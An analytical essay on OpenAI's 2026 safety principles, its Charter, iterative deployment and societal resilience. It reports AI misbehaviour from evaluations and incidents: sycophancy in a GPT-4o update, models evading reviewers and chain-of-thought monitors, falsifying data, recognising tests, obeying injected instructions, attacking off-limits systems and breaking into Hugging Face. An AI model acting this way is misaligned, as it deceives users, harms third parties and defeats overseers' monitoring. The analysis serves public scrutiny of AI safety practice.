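Business Insider's third complaint, that OpenAI's commitments had become vaguer, is partly right. In 2018 OpenAI used "commit" for specific duties, such as helping a rival. The word almost disappears in 2026, when Altman uses it only for "doing our part to make the future better than the past". But he writes "we will" twice as often as OpenAI did in the Charter, including in promises about transparency and the Foundation's resources. So OpenAI still makes promises about its own conduct, though it has dropped the promise to help a rival, which might have required it to give up the most.

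### The Charter's present standing

Desmarais took the missing clause to mean that OpenAI "will no longer step aside", but OpenAI has not said so. OpenAI first published the Charter in April 2018, and according to Willison, the wording has not changed since at least March 2019. The text on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026, two months after Altman's post, matched a copy that an outside archive had stored on 8 April. The website introduces the Charter in the present tense, as the principles "we use".

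OpenAI originally gave the Charter considerable authority. Jack Clark, then its strategy and communications director, told a congressional subcommittee in April 2018 that the Charter "governs" how OpenAI approaches its mission (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). A year later, OpenAI put the Charter ahead of its investors' returns.

The 2025 restructuring gave the Charter some official backing. The California Attorney General's agreement covers the Charter's publication. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) goes a little further and lists as a condition that the business will use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. If so, the stop-and-assist clause still applies, even if Altman's post omits it.

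This backing has limits. OpenAI's nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the business's mission, but the agreement has no similar rule for changes to the Charter. The agreement also covers only OpenAI and the Attorney General, so a rival that thought it had met the conditions for OpenAI's help would probably have no claim under it.

OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the Charter or the 2026 principles prevail where they differ. Altman says his five principles "guide our work", which is close to how OpenAI describes the Charter. TechRadar thought his byline made the new text look like a personal mission statement, which would be a reason to treat the Charter as more official. Not For Private Gain reads the restructuring agreements as binding the business to the Charter. In September 2026 it asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on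 the mission that the Charter's stop-and-assist promise stands, and to describe any preparations for acting on it.

The Musk trial did not settle any of this. Musk sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, but the jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form, whether he had sued in time, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

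Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled whether OpenAI must keep the promises it made to everyone in the Charter. The court would have had to decide whether OpenAI's co-founders misused Musk's donations and broke promises they had made to him, according to the Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

### The mission in the tax returns

OpenAI changed the description of its purpose in its tax returns more openly than it changed the Charter. As an American charity, its nonprofit has to describe its mission or main activities in a return each year. Willison (2026) explains in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the tax authorities can use this description to judge whether the organisation is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption.

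Willison compared the returns for 2016 to 2024. In the earliest, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans and capabilities openly. It dropped the line about openness in the return for 2018, the year it predicted in the Charter that it would publish less. In 2021 it wrote that it aimed to develop and deploy safe AI itself, rather than help the world build it. In 2022 it added that its AI should benefit humanity "safely".

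The return for 2024, which became public in November 2025, reduces all this to one sentence: OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It no longer mentions safety, and it drops the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which OpenAI had included every year until then.

Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that "safely" had been in every earlier return. Her list of the wordings shows it only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, although all the earlier ones mention "safe" AI technology. She also quoted Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the deletion. He took the deletion and the restructuring together as a sign that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safe products. He argued that it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety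 when neither mission mentions it.

The new mission wording in OpenAI's 2024 tax return matches the mission it had already set out in its 2018 Charter. OpenAI says its words and approach changed over time to serve the same goal of benefiting humanity. But in the Charter, the mission comes just before an aim to build "safe and beneficial AGI", and a section on safety follows. The tax return gives the mission without this context.

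On safety and security issues, directors of the business are allowed to consider only the mission, which strengthens Ebrahim's point about accountability. A mission that does not mention safety gives them little guidance on how much risk to accept, so they have to look elsewhere to learn what it requires. The Delaware Department of Justice described the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, which suggests that at least one regulator would not accept the short wording as an excuse for neglecting safety. The Charter is more detailed, so it matters whether OpenAI still considers the Charter's safety clauses binding.

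### Whether the change weakens safety

Critics can make a strong case against dropping the stop-and-assist clause, the only promise in either document that could have required OpenAI to give up its chance to be first to AGI. Keeping that promise would have required little sacrifice in 2018, when OpenAI had no products. By April 2026, investor demand had pushed the value of its rival Anthropic to about $1 trillion in private share trading, above OpenAI's own value, according to the Business Insider comparison in index.vn. Share prices don't measure how close each company is to AGI. Still, Altman left the promise out just as OpenAI faced a competitor strong enough to make keeping it a major sacrifice.

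OpenAI's view of competition also seems to have changed. In 2018 the company feared that a race would leave no time for precautions. In November 2026 it wrote that commercial competition "drives progress" and helps prevent concentration of power, although it made this point in a proposal for shared limits on AI.

In OpenAI's defence, it wrote the Charter as a laboratory thinking about a future technology. By 2026 its products were in wide use, and existing models could already do harm. heise noted that OpenAI had once concentrated on long-term risks and the responsible development of AGI, but now described AI as a tool that was already changing work, education and government. Altman accordingly writes about harms to individuals and damage to society as well as catastrophes. The Charter addresses harmful uses in only part of one sentence, in which OpenAI promises to avoid enabling them.

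A promise that depends on who gets close to AGI first may also be a poor fit for today's industry. Several companies release stronger models every few months, and people may not agree on when one of them has reached AGI. If OpenAI waited for that moment, it might fail to act on a dangerous model that nobody had classified as AGI. A promise to act on serious problems could apply much earlier.

The best argument for dropping the stop-and-assist clause is that the clause could concentrate power. If OpenAI joined the leading project, two of the strongest developers would become one, and fewer people would control AGI. Desmarais reported that Altman, writing on his personal blog in April 2026, said AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and proposed sharing the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. The Charter's remedy for a dangerous race could therefore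 conflict with democratization, the principle Altman now puts first.

These arguments justify Altman's additions better than his omissions. A company can protect today's users and still promise to spread its safety research. That research is worth more to society than it was in 2018, because more people now depend on models that OpenAI does not make. The argument about power is a good reason not to merge with a rival, but OpenAI could have replaced the old promise with one that kept the two companies separate. For instance, it could have offered to slow its own training and share its safety methods when a careful competitor was ahead. This would have eased the race without giving a single project control of AGI.

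## Whether releasing AI in steps reduces risk

Altman left out the promise to step aside for a rival and relies heavily on how OpenAI releases its own models. He calls iterative deployment "one of the most important things we've figured out".

Releasing AI in steps and learning from each one reduces risk only under certain conditions:

- Harms appear early, while they are still small.
- The developer can reverse them.
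- Capability grows in steps small enough for lessons from one model to apply to the next.
- Those lessons arrive before the next model does.

### The procedure and where it can fail

OpenAI describes roughly six steps in its accounts of its releases. Each step can fail in a different way, with different signs that outsiders can look for.

| Step | What can go wrong | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
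| Test the model before release | The tests omit the behaviour that matters, or the model behaves better because it recognises a test | Users find a fault that OpenAI had no test for |
| Compare the results with the Preparedness Framework's thresholds | OpenAI underrates the model or accepts weak safeguards | A model rated below a threshold does what the threshold describes |
| Limit access | The first users are too few, or too well-behaved, to reveal the fault | Problems appear only after the wider release |
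| Watch how people use it | OpenAI measures the wrong thing, or misusers hide what they are doing | Victims, reporters or police find the harm first |
| Correct or withdraw the model | The harm has already spread, or OpenAI hesitates to withdraw a popular product | A long delay between the first warning and the correction |
| Widen access | OpenAI follows a timetable whatever the evidence | Wider access with no new findings to support it |

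The most formal step is comparing a model with the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it could open unprecedented new ones. Under the Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection, but OpenAI's top management makes the final decision.

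The Preparedness Framework specifies when a model needs safeguards, but not how well they must work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 version, praises its clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together. But the review objects that the Framework generally does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard will hold, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would also make an exception for competition and consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

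### GPT-2 and the history of the idea

OpenAI first released a model in stages in 2019. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. In February it released only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, calls this "staged release" and says the intervals allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

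OpenAI used the intervals for research with outside partners. Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text, and the average score out of 10 rose from 6.07 for the May model to 6.72 for the August model and 6.91 for the full one. The small size of the last increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector recognised only about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which was not enough to rely on the detector alone. After nine months OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

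This was a reasonable test of the next step, because OpenAI measured how much more convincing each larger model was before releasing it. But OpenAI's control was limited. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Although OpenAI could still hold back a larger model, it could not recall one it had released, because it published the parameters for anyone to download and keep.

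Some researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract publicity. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had also released its own language model in stages. Clark, by then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

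By 2023 OpenAI was giving a broader reason for gradual release. It argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that deploying weaker systems first would help to avoid "one shot to get it right" situations and would give the public and governments time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write rules. OpenAI said it would "significantly change" its plans if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, for example because deployment helped malicious people or sped up an unsafe race. It also thought developers should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems.

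OpenAI's next statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, was more confident. The company wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It reasoned that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI said it might still limit a riskier model to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed and keep the model itself private.

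In that post, OpenAI used GPT-2 as an example of its old way of thinking, when it treated the systems of the time with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had helped plan the GPT-2 release and objected publicly. According to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared what it learned at each step. He said none of the caution had depended on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

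Brundage worried less about the historical record than about the burden of proof he thought the post set up, under which OpenAI would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI did not respond when Nolan asked for comment. It seems to have changed the post's description of the caution from "disproportionate" to the milder "outsized", since thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version with the stronger word. The post still uses GPT-2 as the example of a mistake.

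In 2025, OpenAI contrasted its treatment of GPT-2 with iterative deployment. In the 2026 principles, Altman instead says that the concern about GPT-2 led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, though he calls it "a misplaced worry". His account partly agrees with Brundage's.

But calling the precaution "misplaced" means judging it by how things turned out. Nobody knew in February 2019 what GPT-2 would do to society, and OpenAI found out through the staged release. That release fits Altman's own rule about caution under uncertainty almost exactly. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) discusses an essay in which Clark later took a different lesson from it. He compared GPT-2 to a financial trade, where somebody can be right about what will happen and still be wrong about when. A developer that treats every early warning as a mistake will find it harder to act on the next one.

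### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, with an updated version. The new version was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI withdrew the model quickly once it recognised the fault, and the episode lasted about five days.

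OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the earlier steps had failed. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

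Limiting access did not help because OpenAI's trial measured whether users liked the model. People often like being flattered, so a sycophantic model can do well in such a trial, and a trial ten times larger would probably have been just as misleading. OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and it believed this had helped to weaken the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. User approval therefore probably contributed to the fault as well as helping the model pass the trial.

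OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. If even a tiny fraction acted on bad advice, that could be thousands of people, but OpenAI published no estimate of how many did. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, so users had little reason to be wary.

OpenAI learned from the episode. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the evidence rested on judgement, and to consider an extra trial with volunteers. These changes make the same mistake less likely. However, OpenAI promised them only after the fault had reached the public, and it could have stopped the release by giving more weight to its own testers.

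### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was much more careful with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

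In further tests, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it made a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. OpenAI concluded from these tests that Astra met the threshold, and said so on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then, it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards.

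OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT subscribers and software developers would get it "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities at first, and approved defenders would get access later. For everyone else, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, applied stricter limits to accounts it judged risky, and added automated monitors that could stop a task.

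OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a series of tests, most of which were run without the full set of safeguards the models have in normal use.

| What the test measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber requests designed to defeat its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Worked round a warning or barrier in an office task | 64% | 19% |
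| Attacked an off-limits system planted in a very hard cyber exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obeyed malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

Astra did better on every line. But it still complied with about one in twelve of the cyber requests designed to defeat its safeguards, and OpenAI relied on the other layers to catch those. The Framework does not specify whether 91.5 per cent is enough, so OpenAI had to decide for itself, and it concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk.

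Results from outside testers were less reassuring. In simulated cyber exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Astra attacked open-source software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The institute could not tell how much of this behavior came from Astra treating the targets as probably simulated.

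Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. It caught the model falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed that it recognised a test in 50.6 per cent of samples. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

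OpenAI's own simulation of coding tasks is better evidence. Astra showed awareness of being tested in only 9.6 per cent of those tasks, and it still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than its predecessor when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model showed such awareness. This supports the claim that Astra is better behaved, but does not establish how it will behave when its actions have real consequences.

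Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors partly depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, and Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour in that reasoning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported that Astra can at times attempt to evade human monitoring. That slightly overstates the evidence, most of which comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Still, OpenAI wrote that if later models continued the trend, it would soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

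The Astra release followed the early steps of the procedure closely. OpenAI measured a danger, applied its threshold, accepted a delay and kept the riskiest abilities from most users. It also published results that made the model look worse. Its plan for widening access is harder to defend. On the first day, OpenAI promised Astra to all paying subscribers within days, which left little time to learn from the organisations that had it first. By 29 September it had also launched "dots", continuously running agents based on Astra. Outsiders know little about the government's part in the testing, because Brockman declined to explain the process when Fortune (2026) asked.

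### How well the conditions hold

Common harms appear early, as they did within days of the GPT-4o update, but rare ones may not. If a model causes a serious harm once in every 100,000 sessions, a trial of 1,000 sessions has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. OpenAI would need about 300,000 sessions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Somebody planning a biological attack will also try to hide it, so the first visible case might be the attack itself. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from AI, told Nolan that gradual releases can expose the public to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them.

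Developers can learn from smaller cases of misuse how to prevent larger ones. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February 2026, when it first deployed a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The chance to learn this way is the best argument for iterative deployment, because developers can't test in the lab for everything that millions of people will try.

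OpenAI can replace a model on its own servers in a day, but it can't recall stolen data, an attack method a user has copied, or a pathogen somebody has released. It also can't recall a model whose parameters it has published. For this reason, thezvi distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment and accepts that a developer can responsibly move faster when it can still switch the model off. Early limits on access are most valuable for harms that can't be undone later.

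The condition that capability grows in small steps is more doubtful. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often with minor changes, but he was not convinced that OpenAI's successive models would differ so little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI, complained in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) that OpenAI had not made clear what it meant by "continuous" progress.

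Even smooth progress can produce a sudden increase in danger. If a cyberattack takes 20 steps and all of them must succeed, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete the attack about 12 per cent of the time. Raising its success rate per step to 99 per cent raises its chance of completing the attack to about 82 per cent.

OpenAI's record in 2026 fits this pattern. It went from its first High model in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in about six months. Astra could also do much harder tasks than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, which weakened a safeguard. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Critics of its approach would agree, and thezvi concludes that iterative deployment is good only if the developer also uses it to decide when to stop.

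Lessons from a release often come too late to shape the next model's main training. Brockman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT with an older model. OpenAI then held GPT-4 back until March 2023. It could use what it learned from ChatGPT to improve GPT-4's safeguards, but not to decide whether to build GPT-4. Similarly, OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August 2026, six days before it released Astra. By then it had learned from tests and from incidents inside the company, but not from the public's use of Astra.

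### Harm before release

Altman writes about learning from how AI systems interact with the world, and he mainly means released products. But a developer has its most capable models for weeks or months before the public does. Its staff use them to write software and do research, and it tests them on tasks that may involve attacking computer systems. A model can cause harm during this time, and withdrawing a product would not help.

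Researchers had described this gap before OpenAI's incidents in 2026. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, argues that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, and finds that such use appears to have no rules. It also warns that competition may lead companies to keep their best models from the public. Society would have fewer chances to adapt to each new level of capability, which is half the purpose of iterative deployment. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds that external checks still largely miss the risks of using models internally before release, and examines whether internal auditors could help catch them.

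OpenAI reported an example of its own in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). During internal use, a model designed to work alone for long periods had found ways round its restrictions, which the company's tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, made new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

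OpenAI reasonably took this as support for iterative deployment, since the same cycle of limited use, observation and correction worked without exposing any customers to the model. But a model that few people are allowed to use can still reach outside systems. In the same month, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and OpenAI did not know until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). The models harmed a company that had not chosen to use them. Outsiders also learn from internal failures only if the developer or a victim reports them.

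In August OpenAI acknowledged that more capable models are riskier to develop and test internally. Its monitoring had focused on internal use and major training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated that this added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. For Astra, it also required alignment tests before internal use and initially restricted its own staff's access.

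These measures apply the logic of staged release inside the company, a use that Altman's principles barely mention. However, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only when a model reaches the Critical threshold, and OpenAI cannot know whether a model has reached it until it has trained and tested the model. OpenAI began requiring monitoring of all use of Astra with tools only after deciding in August that the model might be Critical. By then, its staff had been working with Astra under weaker controls.

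## Whether a better-prepared society reduces risk

Altman presents resilience as protection in case OpenAI's own safeguards fail or the danger comes from another developer's model. Resilience reduces risk only if defenders prepare enough in time.

### Acting after the model exists

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces the harm from an AI system through five stages. A developer creates a capability, people gain access to it, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Alignment, refusals and staged release act on the first two stages. Adaptation, in the paper's sense, acts on the last three without changing the model.

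Their example is a criminal who uses a model to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company can defend itself without any change to the model. It can make its employees' names and addresses harder to find, train staff to recognise such emails, and let very few people open the most sensitive files. It can also store false documents among the real ones, so that a thief who gets in does not know which to trust.

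Society can prevent an attack, detect it early or limit the damage. Altman's two examples, a new pathogen and a cyberattack, require different measures at each stage.

| Point of action | New pathogen | Cyberattack on a water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | DNA suppliers refuse dangerous orders | Engineers repair flaws before attackers find them |
| Detect | Laboratories notice an unfamiliar outbreak early | Staff notice an intruder in the network |
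| Limit damage | Masks, clean indoor air and medicines slow the disease | Manual controls, spare equipment and quick repairs keep water flowing |

A safe model would refuse to help with either attack, so nobody would have to detect or survive it. Refusals are the better protection where they work, but Bernardi and colleagues expect them to cover less of the danger over time because training is getting cheaper. The computing for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million by one estimate. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Some developers also release models whose safeguards anyone can cheaply remove.

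Refusals also hinder legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers asking about virology. If society could cope with more misuse, developers could safely restrict their models less. This is a real benefit, and it also gives OpenAI a commercial reason to favor resilience, since it could sell more capable products to more people.

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to come up with possible measures but do not estimate how well any would work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends resilience as an extra layer of defence for when technical safeguards fail, but calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

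### Defences against any pathogen

A vaccine protects against one pathogen or a group of close relatives, so scientists usually need to identify the pathogen before they can make one. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to shorten it to 100 days. If cases doubled every week, an outbreak would grow more than 16,000-fold in that time.

Pathogen-agnostic countermeasures work even when nobody knows which pathogen is spreading, so people can have them ready beforehand. A well-fitting respirator filters particles from the air its wearer breathes. Indoor air cleaning protects a whole room by filtering the air or inactivating airborne germs with ultraviolet light. Redesigning a virus to escape existing vaccines would do little to defeat either measure.

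These measures don't have to be perfect. In an invented example, each infected person infects three others. Masks that halve transmission would lower that number to 1.5, and air cleaning that cuts the remaining transmission by 40 per cent would lower it to 0.9. The outbreak would then shrink, although neither measure could have stopped it alone.

Detection can also be pathogen-agnostic. A test for influenza finds only influenza, but a laboratory that sequences all the genetic material in sewage can notice an unfamiliar sequence that becomes more common each week. With an early warning, people know when to put on their masks and vaccine developers have more time.

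Companies that make DNA to order can help with prevention by checking each order against a list of known dangerous sequences, but an AI-designed sequence might not resemble anything on the list. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the organisations OpenAI supports, therefore screens for what a sequence would do. This kind of check would become more valuable if safeguards on biological models failed. By its own summary, the UK AI Security Institute found in October 2026 that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard for open protein models, but would not necessarily survive further training.

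OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme gives vetted developers sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research introduced in April 2026. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists Fourth Eon among the first users. OpenAI is also extending access to CEPI, selected American government bodies and allied partners. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for instance, is examining whether AI tools can help its scientists pick better candidates for medical countermeasures. The partners describe what they hope to do with the model, but OpenAI has not yet reported a finished defence.

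Better research tools cannot fill every gap. Clean air does little against a disease that spreads through water or insects, and filters protect only the buildings that have them. Somebody has to pay for the filters and install them in schools, offices and hospitals before an outbreak. On OpenAI's own assessment, the biological danger preceded the Foundation's programme by about eleven months. OpenAI first treated a model as having High capability in biology in July 2025, and the Foundation set out its biological programme in June 2026.

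### Repairing software before attackers reach it

In cybersecurity, a model that can find an unknown flaw in a program can help a criminal break in or help the program's owner fix the flaw first. The owner gives the model the source code, has it confirm a suspected flaw on an isolated copy of the program, and asks it to write a fix. Engineers test the fix and publish it as an update, or patch. Each organisation that uses the program stays exposed until it installs the patch.

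Defenders can study code and system settings that outsiders can't see, and one repair to a widely used open-source program protects everyone who installs it. A developer can also reserve a model's full cyber abilities for vetted defenders, as OpenAI planned to do with GPT-6 Astra. After attacks on American water systems in 2026, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical help. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that teams used this help to find problems, write patches and confirm the fixes while the water kept running. This is a useful example of the method working, though OpenAI doesn't say how many flaws or utilities were involved.

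In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders. Automated tools work well when success is easy to check, as it is for an attacker, whose program either gets in or doesn't. Defenders often can't tell whether a change has worked. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad patch can shut down the business it was supposed to protect. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down even when they have the better model.

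### An illustrative head start

Whether repairs come in time depends on how long defenders have and how fast they work. Suppose a new model can find a certain kind of flaw, defenders halve the number of exposed systems every three months, and attackers gain the same capability after six months. By then, 25 per cent of the systems would still be exposed. With a head start of nine months, the figure would be 12.5 per cent, and with three months it would be 50 per cent.

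If *t* is the head start and *h* is the time defenders need to halve the exposure, the share still exposed when attacks begin is (1/2)^(*t*/*h*). The table adds a slower group of defenders, who need six months to halve the exposure.

| Head start | Exposed if defenders halve it every 3 months | Exposed if they halve it every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 71% |
| 6 months | 25% | 50% |
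| 9 months | 12.5% | 35% |

If defenders work half as fast, they need twice the head start to get the same result. Free tools and training can help them work faster. A developer can also lengthen the head start by delaying a release or restricting access, but only until somebody else builds a similar model.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, offer the best public evidence on the length of the head start, because nobody can withdraw these models or monitor their users. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that they were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short cyber tasks, the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released almost seven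 months earlier.

At the repair speed in the example, a lag of 6 to 10 months would leave 25 to 10 per cent of systems exposed, while a lag of 4 to 7 months would leave 40 to 20 per cent exposed. Shortening the lag by two or three months could therefore nearly double the number of potential victims.

The lag is uncertain. AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026, but it also thought it had slightly underestimated what the open models could do. In late November the NCSC blamed a rise in AI-assisted attacks partly on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). These resellers sell unauthorised access to commercial models, so some attackers won't wait for open models to catch up.

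There is less evidence on how fast defenders work. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Horne also said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. These figures count the patches that software makers published, but the example depends on how many hospitals or water companies installed them.

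Recent attacks suggest that organisations are slow to install fixes. In early November, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the large number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attacks were succeeding against problems that organisations could already have fixed. This supports the case for resilience, since ordinary precautions would have stopped many of these attacks, but it also suggests that those precautions take a long time to put in place.

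The example also assumes a fixed set of flaws. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models have since exceeded that trend. Even at the February rate, tasks would become about 2.4 times as long during a six-month head start. A newer model could therefore find more flaws after defenders had repaired everything an earlier one could find.

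### The network tests of December 2026

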